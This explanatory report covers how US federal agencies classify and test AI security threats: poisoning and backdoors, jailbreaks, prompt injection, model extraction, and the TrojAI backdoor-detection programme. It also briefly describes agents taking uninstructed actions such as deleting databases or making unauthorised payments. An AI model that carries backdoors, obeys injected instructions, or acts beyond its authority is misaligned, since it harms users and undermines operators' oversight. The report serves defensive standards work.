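# How NIST and Other US Federal Agencies Develop Security Standards for Large AI Models

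## What is being protected, and which agencies set the standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Commerce Department that writes measurement methods, technical standards and guidelines. It does not regulate anyone, but federal agencies and many companies that sell to the government base much of their computer security on its documents because laws, contracts and presidential orders refer to them. NIST has extended this work to large AI models, alongside the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Energy Department's laboratories and several agencies that fund research. They all aim to stop outsiders from stealing models, tampering with them or manipulating them in use. Since 29 September 2026, federal agencies have written "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, including in the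 titles of their newest documents. For now, the two terms cover the same systems.

### The parts of a large AI model

The core of a large AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. A developer starts with nearly random weights and uses software to process an enormous body of text, images or other records, called the training data. After each batch, the software adjusts the weights slightly so that the model's predictions fit the data better. The finished weights are ordinary computer files, so anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without paying for the training.

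To use a model, a person or program sends it a prompt. The operator's software usually adds standing instructions, and often documents it has looked up, before the model computes a reply. Many systems also give the model tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or a payment account. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt for the next step. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, calls such a system an agent, meaning one that takes in information and acts on its surroundings by itself in pursuit of a goal someone has set. All of this runs in data centres full of specialised processors. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 25 September, treats these sites as a form of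 high-performance computing, the field that includes scientific supercomputers.

US law defines information security by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and availability means that authorised users can reach it when they need it. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a project that adapts the agency's catalogue of security safeguards to AI, applies these properties to AI systems and their components, such as training and test data, weights and configuration settings. The table applies them to each part of a system.

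| Part | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders read private or licensed records | Someone plants or alters records, and the model learns a falsehood or a hidden behaviour | The developer cannot retrain the model or trace a fault |
| Weights | A thief runs the model, studies it or trains away its refusals | Someone edits or swaps the files, and the model behaves differently | The operator loses its last good copy, or withdraws one it no longer trusts |
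| Software and settings | Attackers learn the standing instructions, filters or access keys | Malicious code arrives in a borrowed component, or someone turns off a filter | A fault or an attack crashes the service |
| Data centre | An intruder reads weights or customers' data from memory or storage | Altered hardware undermines every safeguard that runs on it | Power, cooling or the network fails |
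| Prompts and added documents | Outsiders read what users asked or attached | Text hidden in a document steers the model away from the user's request | Floods of requests use up the computing capacity |
| Tools | An agent passes on files or passwords within its reach | An agent changes records, sends messages or spends money without authority | A blocked tool halts the work, or a runaway agent disables a system that others need |

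Some of these losses are much harder to repair than others. A company cannot recall stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, and the thief's copy works as well as the original. Corrupted training data affects the weights, which engineers cannot read line by line as they would a program, so the corruption may go unnoticed until a particular prompt reveals it. Data-centre failures are more familiar to operators, who have dealt with them for decades.

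Some developers deliberately give up the confidentiality of their weights by publishing them, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Integrity still matters, because everyone who downloads such a model needs to know that the files are the ones the developer released and that the developer did not build in a hidden behaviour. The official tasks of NIST's AI testing centre include searching foreign models for such behaviour, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*.

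### Securing models, defending networks and making behaviour safe

Officials use "AI security" to mean more than one thing. Securing a model means protecting it, and the people and data that depend on it, against attackers. In cyber defence, the model is a tool for protecting something else. A hospital, for example, might use AI to find flaws in its own software before criminals do. Work on safe behaviour concerns whether a model does what its developer and users intend, even when nobody is attacking it. For example, it should not delete a database to finish a task sooner.

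Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers both securing models and defending networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI in the order as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order directs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of military, national security and civilian federal systems. This mostly protects existing networks, and the weights of a model running on a well-defended network can still be easy to copy.

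Security and safe behaviour overlap in AI agents, and NIST, NSA and CISA have tried to distinguish two kinds of incident. They describe a cybersecurity incident as one in which a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, their term for one whose source is the AI system, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's policies or safeguards. Instructions from an attacker count as instructions, so if an agent leaks files because someone hid a command in a web page, the agencies do not treat the hidden command as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that breaks into another company's server on its own initiative causes both kinds of incident. One that makes unauthorised payments or misuses a robot arm may cause only a control incident.

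The distinction is less clear than these cases suggest. The statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the three agencies quote, also covers violations of security policies and acceptable-use policies, and many uninstructed actions would violate one or the other. Operators also have to know the cause before they can apply the distinction. Someone who finds an agent copying files may need days to establish whether a planted instruction caused it or the model acted on its own, and the first response in either case is to cut off access and preserve the logs.

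Cyber defence also overlaps with the other two jobs. A model that searches federal networks for flaws needs access to those networks and builds up a list of weaknesses, so anyone who takes over the model gains both. The same skill is useful to attackers. Developers shape the model's behaviour by training it to refuse requests for help with attacks. A thief with the weights can train those refusals away, so this safeguard depends on keeping the weights secure.

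### Standards, guidelines, frameworks, controls and regulations

Journalists often write "NIST standards" for documents that NIST calls guidelines, and the difference affects who has to follow them. A standard is a specification, issued by a recognised body, against which someone can check a product or practice. It may be voluntary or compulsory. A guideline recommends a way of doing something and leaves room for judgement. A framework groups activities or desired results under headings, without prescribing methods, so that an organisation can see what it has and what it lacks. A control is a single technical or organisational safeguard that staff can put in place and an assessor can verify. A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under a statute and that binds those it covers.

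The encryption of stored weights illustrates each. The NIST standard FIPS 197 specifies a cipher down to the operations on each block of data. The NIST guideline SP 800-57 recommends how to manage the keys. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists the protection of stored data as a result to achieve but does not specify how. The control SC-28, in the catalogue SP 800-53, calls for the protection of stored information, and an assessor can test whether a system has it. A regulation would be a procurement rule that required suppliers to encrypt the weights they hold for the government.

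NIST's main types of document differ in force as well as in content:

- **Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)** are the compulsory ones. The Secretary of Commerce approves them, and they bind federal agencies, though not for national security systems.
- **Special Publications (SPs)** hold most of the detailed guidance. NIST's *Reports by Series* lists SP 800 as the series on computer security and SP 1800 as the series of cybersecurity practice guides. These are guidelines, but a FIPS or a White House policy can oblige agencies to use them: agencies must select their controls from SP 800-53, for example.
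- **Interagency or Internal Reports (IRs)** carry research findings, background studies and some drafts of applied guidance. They impose nothing by themselves.
- **The Cybersecurity Framework**, now in version 2.0, groups security work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Organisations of any kind can use it.
- **The AI Risk Management Framework** of 2023 has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers much more than security, including fairness, privacy and reliability.

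In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, Congress directed NIST to write the AI framework, which the House Science Committee (2026) describes as voluntary. The control overlays and the data-centre draft are also guidelines. None of these documents is a FIPS, so each is binding only if another instrument makes it so.

### The agencies and what they can compel

NIST can publish, test and convene, but it cannot inspect or fine companies. It divides its AI work between two units, according to a March 2026 briefing (NIST, 2026). The Information Technology Laboratory produces the SP 800 series. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates the most advanced models, and its stated aims include the secure deployment of American AI and its adoption across the economy.

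**CAISI** makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It has no power to demand access to a model or hold back a release. NIST also assigns it to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised it and renamed it CAISI, and the title of his statement on the change called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The centre kept the task of testing for dangerous capabilities after "safety" was dropped from its name.

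**The NSA** collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems, the government computers that handle classified information or serve military and intelligence missions. Its director can issue binding directives to the agencies that run those systems. Its AI Security Center publishes advice for a wider audience, including defence contractors and AI companies. Following that advice is voluntary unless a contract requires it.

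**CISA**, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks. The department issues binding operational directives through CISA, and these can order civilian agencies to fix a flaw by a set date. CISA cannot issue such orders for the NSA's systems or require a private AI developer to adopt a particular control.

**The Energy Department's laboratories** contribute supercomputers, classified facilities and expertise in nuclear and other weapons. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a programme that combines the laboratories' computers and data in a single AI platform for research. NIST joined the programme in August with two projects on manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). The platform gives the department a large AI system of its own to protect. The department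 can set security terms for its own sites and contractors, but the laboratories have no regulatory authority.

The remaining agencies fund research. **The National Science Foundation (NSF)** supports work at universities and elsewhere and can attach conditions to its grants. **The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)** pays companies and universities to attempt difficult technical projects for the military, usually over a few years. **The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA)** does similar work for the intelligence agencies. DARPA and IARPA can require results from those they pay, but they cannot make other agencies use the resulting methods, which is one reason NIST's common guidance matters.

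Of these agencies, the NSA and CISA issue orders to other government bodies, but none has a general power to tell a private developer how to guard its weights. Industry may gain a larger role. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may permit leading companies to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. His authority to do so comes from the plan for the "Super Intelligence Force", a White House task force that President Trump announced in October 2026.

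### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September 2026. It requires agencies to use the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for AI in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations the week before, then put it to a vote among his social media followers. It won 65% of more than 50,000 votes against "superior intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

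The order changes no agency's powers. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that SI has the same statutory definition as AI: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter fits that definition. In philosophy and AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical mind far beyond any human one, but the term "SI systems" in a federal document does not imply that such a mind exists.

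Several offices and projects have new names as a result.

| Owner | Name before the order | Name since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| NSA | AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center |
| NIST | Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) |

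Older documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework keep their original wording, while CAISI's newest draft is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra help a person gets from an AI system. Anyone searching the government's guidance needs to use both terms. Dickey says in *AI by any other name?* that the practical problem for companies is managing two vocabularies, since state laws, contracts and internal policies still use "AI". Wiley Rein adds international industry standards to that list. The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI to put before Congress. Only Congress can change the wording of the statutes, including the one that assigned NIST its AI framework.

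## Classifying the attacks on AI models

Before an agency can require protection against an attack, buyers, suppliers and assessors must agree on what the attack's name means. A supplier that promises protection against "poisoning" may have searched its training data for planted records but done nothing about hidden behaviour in the weights of a model it obtained elsewhere. The two problems need different safeguards and tests. NIST has worked on a common vocabulary since October 2019, when Tabassi, Burns and colleagues published the draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019). The latest final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. It is voluntary and intended to supply terms for later standards and practice guides.

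Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. The taxonomy includes reconstructing part of a model by sending it carefully chosen questions, but excludes ordinary break-ins, such as logging in with a stolen password and copying the weights. A later section covers that kind of theft.

### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces content such as text or images. They sort attacks on each kind by the stage of the model's life cycle, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows.

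The stage of an attack is either training, which includes later fine-tuning on smaller datasets, or deployment, when people use the finished model. Three of the attacker's goals match the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the previous section, though researchers in this field usually write "privacy" instead of "confidentiality". Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the model to do something its owner has blocked.

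An attacker may control the training data, weights, source code or documents the model will process, or may only be able to submit prompts like any other user. Attacks are also classified by what the attacker knows, from white-box attacks, with full knowledge of the model, through grey-box attacks, with partial knowledge, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's replies. Black-box attacks are the most realistic against a commercial service, but testers also run white-box attacks to test defences against the worst case. The distinction is less clear when some models have published weights, because an attacker can use full knowledge of an open model to develop a prompt and then try it on a closed one.

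| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Main goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | The input that the model classifies | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Integrity, availability |
| Supply-chain attack | Usually before the buyer's own training | A dataset, model or program from a supplier | Integrity, availability |
| Privacy attack | Deployment | Queries to the model | Privacy |
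| Direct prompting | Deployment | The attacker's own prompts | Misuse, privacy, integrity |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | A web page or document that the model reads | Integrity, privacy, availability |

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The alteration is often one that a person would overlook. Researchers have caused a classifier to misidentify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker who knows nothing about a model's internals can typically find a working alteration in fewer than 1,000 queries.

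Cruder methods seem to be enough for criminals. The taxonomy describes a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using mathematical optimisation.

Three defences have held up better than the rest. In adversarial training, developers generate altered inputs, label them correctly and train the model on them. This takes a lot of computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing adds noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. This provably guarantees that the answer will not change, but only for some inputs and for alterations up to a certain size. Formal verification proves mathematically that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer, but it requires too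 much computing for very large networks. Many other defences seemed sound at first but failed under serious attack. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and another team defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

### Poisoning and supply-chain attacks

Poisoning changes what a model learns. Around 2016, for example, attackers sent millions of emails to try to skew Gmail's spam filter so that it would let later malicious messages through. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its owner can see in the accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers to a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger, so the model can pass ordinary tests.

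Developers can remove training records that look different from the rest, but this works best when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large part of the data. They can also try to reconstruct the trigger or inspect the finished model. Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, and one method requires training thousands of extra models for comparison.

The size of the data makes the problem harder for language models. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. To prevent this, the publisher can release a cryptographic hash of each page, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. The developer can then check each downloaded page against its hash. A match shows that nobody has altered the page since the publisher recorded the hash, but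 not that the page was clean at that time.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker poisons something the developer obtains from someone else. A company might download a free model and fine-tune it on its own records without noticing a backdoor that the supplier planted. Researchers have built backdoors that survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Conventional scanning may find malicious code in a model's files, but it will not find a behaviour stored in the weights. Vassilev and colleagues suggest interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network compute, as a possible way to find such behaviour. They call robustness against poisoned models from suppliers a "critical open problem".

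### A fixed number or a fixed share of poisoned documents

The 2025 edition says that poisoning a language model in practice requires a relatively small portion of the training data. Seven months later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reported that success may depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

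Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The table compares this result with what an attacker would need if success depended on a fixed share of the training tokens. The last row applies the same arithmetic to a model much larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, using an estimate of its training data that Vassilev and colleagues cite.

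| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed at a fixed share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |
| 520 billion | 11 trillion | 0.000004% | About 229,000 |

If attackers had to poison a fixed share of the training data, developers would become safer by collecting more clean data, and random inspections would have a fair chance of finding a problem. If the documents used to train the 13-billion-parameter model average 1,000 tokens, there are 260 million of them. Suppose inspectors read 100,000 at random and recognise any poisoned one they see. They would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one if 5,400 documents were poisoned, and about a 9% chance if 250 were.

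Because an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, adding more clean data does not help, and developers have to focus on individual sources instead. They need to know where each document came from, check that nobody has changed it, and limit how much any unvetted site can contribute. They also have to test the finished model for backdoors, since a few hundred poisoned documents will sometimes get through.

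Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and easier to teach a model than writing code with a subtle flaw. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used fine-tuning to make models comply with harmful requests, but further training on clean data could weaken a backdoor. It is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough to affect a commercial model after all the stages of its training. However, the size of the dataset did not protect the models in these experiments, which gives developers a reason not to rely on it.

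### Privacy attacks

Privacy attacks extract confidential information about a model or its training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, finding a person's record there reveals that they have the disease. Other attacks reconstruct whole records or estimate facts about the dataset, such as the proportion of people from one group. Attackers can also recover details of the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models just by querying them.

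The main defence for training data is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and the developer chooses ε. A value of 1 limits the factor to 2.7, which is strong protection, but the noise needed can make the model much less accurate, so developers often choose larger values. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which by this formula permits a factor of more than 300 million.

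A bound this large guarantees almost nothing in the worst case, though the actual protection may be much better. NIST recommends measuring the actual protection. Developers can put recognisable fake records into the training data and test how much of them the model reveals. Differential privacy does not stop an attacker from extracting the model itself. Query limits slow extraction, but a determined attacker with enough money can get around them.

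### Attacks through prompts

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's own user. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that gets around restrictions on what the model may produce. For instance, a user might get help that a chatbot would otherwise refuse by asking it to play a character with no rules. NIST uses the term direct prompt injection when the user's text competes with more trusted instructions from the operator, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to reveal its standing instructions. With some combinations of model and dataset, researchers have extracted more than 60% of such instructions using a small set of fixed questions.

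Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, use a second model to screen prompts and replies, and ban users who keep trying. The screening model may miss the same attacks as the model it protects. Tests can also understate the danger, because real attackers may have more time, money or luck than the testers. Vassilev and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 remained highly vulnerable. They suggest that operators assume, when designing a system, that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can access it.

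Indirect prompt injection is an attack by a third party, often against the user. An employee might ask an assistant to summarise a web page on which somebody has hidden an instruction to forward the employee's messages. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Databases have long had a similar flaw, which programmers can avoid by sending commands and data separately. Developers of language models can put markers around untrusted text, but the model may still follow instructions inside them.

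Limiting the assistant's permissions is more dependable. If it can read web pages but cannot send messages, a hidden instruction to forward the employee's mail will fail. These limits also make the assistant less useful, because companies want agents that can act. CAISI's agent-hijacking tests, described in the next section, measure how often such attacks succeed.

### What the November 2026 draft changes

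The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* gave the security of agents less than a page. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a new draft with the same title by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and the defences against them, and includes a new index of these attacks. NIST had already updated and restructured the section on generative AI for the 2025 edition.

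| | Final edition, March 2025 | Draft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | AI 100-2 E2025 | SP 2400-102 E2026 |
| Term for the systems | AI | SI |
| Indexes | One, divided into predictive and generative AI | One for attacks on SI, and a new one for attacks on agents |
| Authors | Six | Five of the same six, without Hyrum Anderson of Cisco |

Both abstracts classify attacks by type of model, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. NIST's announcement does not mention the draft dropping any class of attack.

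The indexes give each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection, so that anyone writing a control or test report can specify exactly which attack is involved. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) has carried a notice of an error on the first page of that edition's index, which NIST plans to correct in a future revision. Reviewers have 39 days to check the new classes, compared with more than six months for the draft by Oprea and Vassilev (2023), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

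### NIST's argument from Gödel

When NIST announced the previous edition, it warned developers that there was "no foolproof defense". On 9 June 2026, NIST (2026) offered a mathematical reason for this, a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency said the proof supported a move to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is almost certainly the one in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) by Apostol Vassilev, who works at NIST and is the taxonomy's first author.

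Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic can prove every true statement about it. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. An operator has a policy that forbids certain prompts. Vassilev represents all the safeguards behind it, including filters and monitoring, as a checker. This is a program that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify.
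2. Prompts can be of any length, so there are infinitely many forbidden ones. If there were a longest, an attacker could make a longer one by putting a harmless question about the weather in front of it.
3. Choose any number n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is therefore true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than n bits.
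4. Suppose that the checker could always confirm this statement for at least one forbidden prompt, however large n was. Someone could then write a search program that tries every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, in order of length, until the checker confirms one, and then outputs that prompt. The search program stays short because n appears in it only as a number. If n is one million, writing it takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 50,000.
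5. The search program would then be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would output a prompt that, according to the checker, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker cannot confirm the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that no fixed policy can stop every adversarial prompt, whatever the design of the AI system. He offers a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. He also argues informally that a finite set of rules has to deal with an unlimited number of ambiguous requests. For example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the words alone may not show which.

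The proof does not show how many successful prompts exist, how hard they are to find or how much damage they would do, and it does not give attackers a method for constructing one. A filter that stops nearly all attacks is still worth having.

Applying the theorem to actual attacks is also open to objection. The theorem concerns a statement about program lengths that the checker cannot confirm, whereas a filter only has to decide whether to block a prompt. It can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the shortest program that would print the request. The theorem does not rule out a filter that refuses everything, which would let no attack through. To show that useful safeguards must fail, the proof would need a condition about the legitimate requests they have to allow, and it has none.

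The version for real systems has another weakness. In one of its two cases, short programs can produce every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all of them. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker does not confirm the statement. But the statement is false, so the checker has not missed a truth by failing to confirm it. When the number of possible prompts is finite, a big enough table could hold the right answer for each one. Such a table is logically possible but too large to build. Vassilev points out that the Earth lacks the resources even to test every prompt that fits in a modern system.

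*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that a language model paired with a formal proof checker will always have blind spots, however much data or computing power its developers add. *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (2020) compares Gödel's unprovable sentence to an input that fools a model. Mathematicians can add the sentence to their rules, just as developers can add the input to the training data, but the enlarged set of rules will have another unprovable sentence.

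That comparison also limits what NIST's advice can achieve. An updated set of safeguards stays fixed until the next update, so if the theorem applies to the old set, it applies to the new one too. Vassilev makes a more modest case for updating, arguing that a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones, so defenders should search for new attacks and add rules against those they find. The long record of broken defences supports this advice at least as well as the theorem does. Vassilev and colleagues also note that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that new attacks, further training or added abilities can make it out of date. A buyer would therefore learn little from a one-time certificate about an AI system that is still in use a year later.

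## How federal agencies research and test AI security together

A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test, so a buyer needs another way to check whether a supplier has tampered with it. In February 2019 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, announced the TrojAI programme to develop methods for detecting such tampering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme worked and how much progress it made. NIST ran the tests, and some of the difficulties it encountered recurred when its testing centre, CAISI, began to test AI agents.

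### How TrojAI tested its detectors

IARPA paid four teams of companies and universities to write detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. A separate group set the tasks and built the models for the detectors to examine, so the teams did not grade their own detectors. The group's members came from NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Energy Department's Sandia National Laboratories.

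The testers assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and never sees the training data. They then had to decide what counted as a backdoor, which was difficult. A model that always mistakes one road sign for another may have a backdoor, or its developer may have trained it badly. A carefully altered image can also fool a clean model in much the same way as a trigger fools a backdoored one. The testers therefore made their models as accurate and as resistant to altered inputs as they could, so that detectors would have to find backdoors and not ordinary faults. False alarms were still a problem throughout the programme.

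Each round of detection tests went roughly as follows:

1. The testers trained a set of models for one kind of task, such as classifying images, and put backdoors in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models for the research teams to work with. NIST kept the rest on its own computers, usually in two sets, called the test set and the holdout set.
3. Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the test set in a virtual machine with no network connection and returned a score. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours.
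4. NIST ran detectors on the holdout set as well. A team that submits often enough can learn about hidden test models from its scores alone, and a much worse result on the holdout set would reveal that it had done so.

The testers built 19,264 models in this way, from tiny networks to language models with up to nine billion parameters. They published 1,000 models for the first round in June 2020 but only 12 for a round on language models in April 2024. The reduction was partly deliberate, because a real buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled examples of clean and backdoored models.

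NIST also had to change how it scored detectors. It first used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a detector gave to the right answer, averaged over all the models. Lower scores are better, and a detector that answers 50% every time scores 0.69. A detector that gives a backdoored model a 10% chance of having a backdoor scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it a 0.1% chance scores 6.9. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at telling backdoored models from clean ones.

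The programme eventually made AUC (area under the curve) its main measure. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. A measure can seem reasonable and still reward the wrong skill, which NIST discovered only because several teams were competing to do well on one.

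### What the detectors found

The teams settled on two methods. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the detector has clean models for comparison. In very large models, a backdoor changes the weights too little to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to find the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector picks a label and searches for a small pattern that makes the model give that label to many pictures. If a pattern works suspiciously well, it may be the trigger or something close to it. Trigger inversion takes much more computing, and it assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew. The table gives its best result in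 selected rounds.

| Task of the models | Date of the round | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Classifying images | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
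| Detecting malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Generating text (large language models) | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

Most of these scores are high, but a detector's warnings would be less reliable for a buyer than in the tests, where half the models had backdoors. An AUC of 0.93 would fit a detector that catches about 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flags about 15% of clean ones. If only 10 out of 1,000 downloaded models had backdoors, that detector would give eight or nine correct warnings and nearly 150 false ones.

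The perfect score for language models comes from a test of 12 models. A detector that misjudges one model in ten would still get all 12 right about 28% of the time. The testers made these models by fine-tuning public ones, because training from scratch cost too much. A detector could therefore compare each model with a clean original, which a buyer would not have if the supplier had trained its own model from scratch.

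To enter the April 2024 round, a backdoored model had to respond to its trigger more than 95% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, the testers ran the round's four best detectors on models that had failed this requirement. All four had scored 1.00 in the round, but their results on these models varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This weakness matters because an unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try it many times. Detectors did much better in the same experiment on question-answering models, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05, so the weakness may be specific to some methods or some kinds of model.

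Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were built for. When the testers ran detectors from three image rounds on models from the other two, several that had done well in their own round did poorly. One team's later versions transferred better. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, though the advantage was less consistent on the holdout data.

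Some of the false alarms had a real cause. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like planted ones. A detector that flags such a model has found a weakness, even though nobody tampered with the model. This is useful to a buyer who wants a reliable model, but it complicates the work of an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier is hostile.

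### Removing a backdoor

In its last year TrojAI also tested ways of repairing a model, since throwing away an expensive one is a costly response to a warning. A repair has to disable the trigger without spoiling the model's ordinary work, and the programme combined the two aims in a measure called fidelity:

Fidelity = (S₁ − S₂) / S₁ × C₂ / C₁

S is how often the trigger works, C is the model's score on ordinary tasks, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

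One method, from the research institute SRI, scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. Language models were much harder to repair. In a results table from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after its repairs. The averages in the table imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, and a clean model counts as fully repaired, so even an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry got the triggers' success rate down to about 40%, but it did so by badly damaging the models, which then answered only 25% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, no better than guessing.

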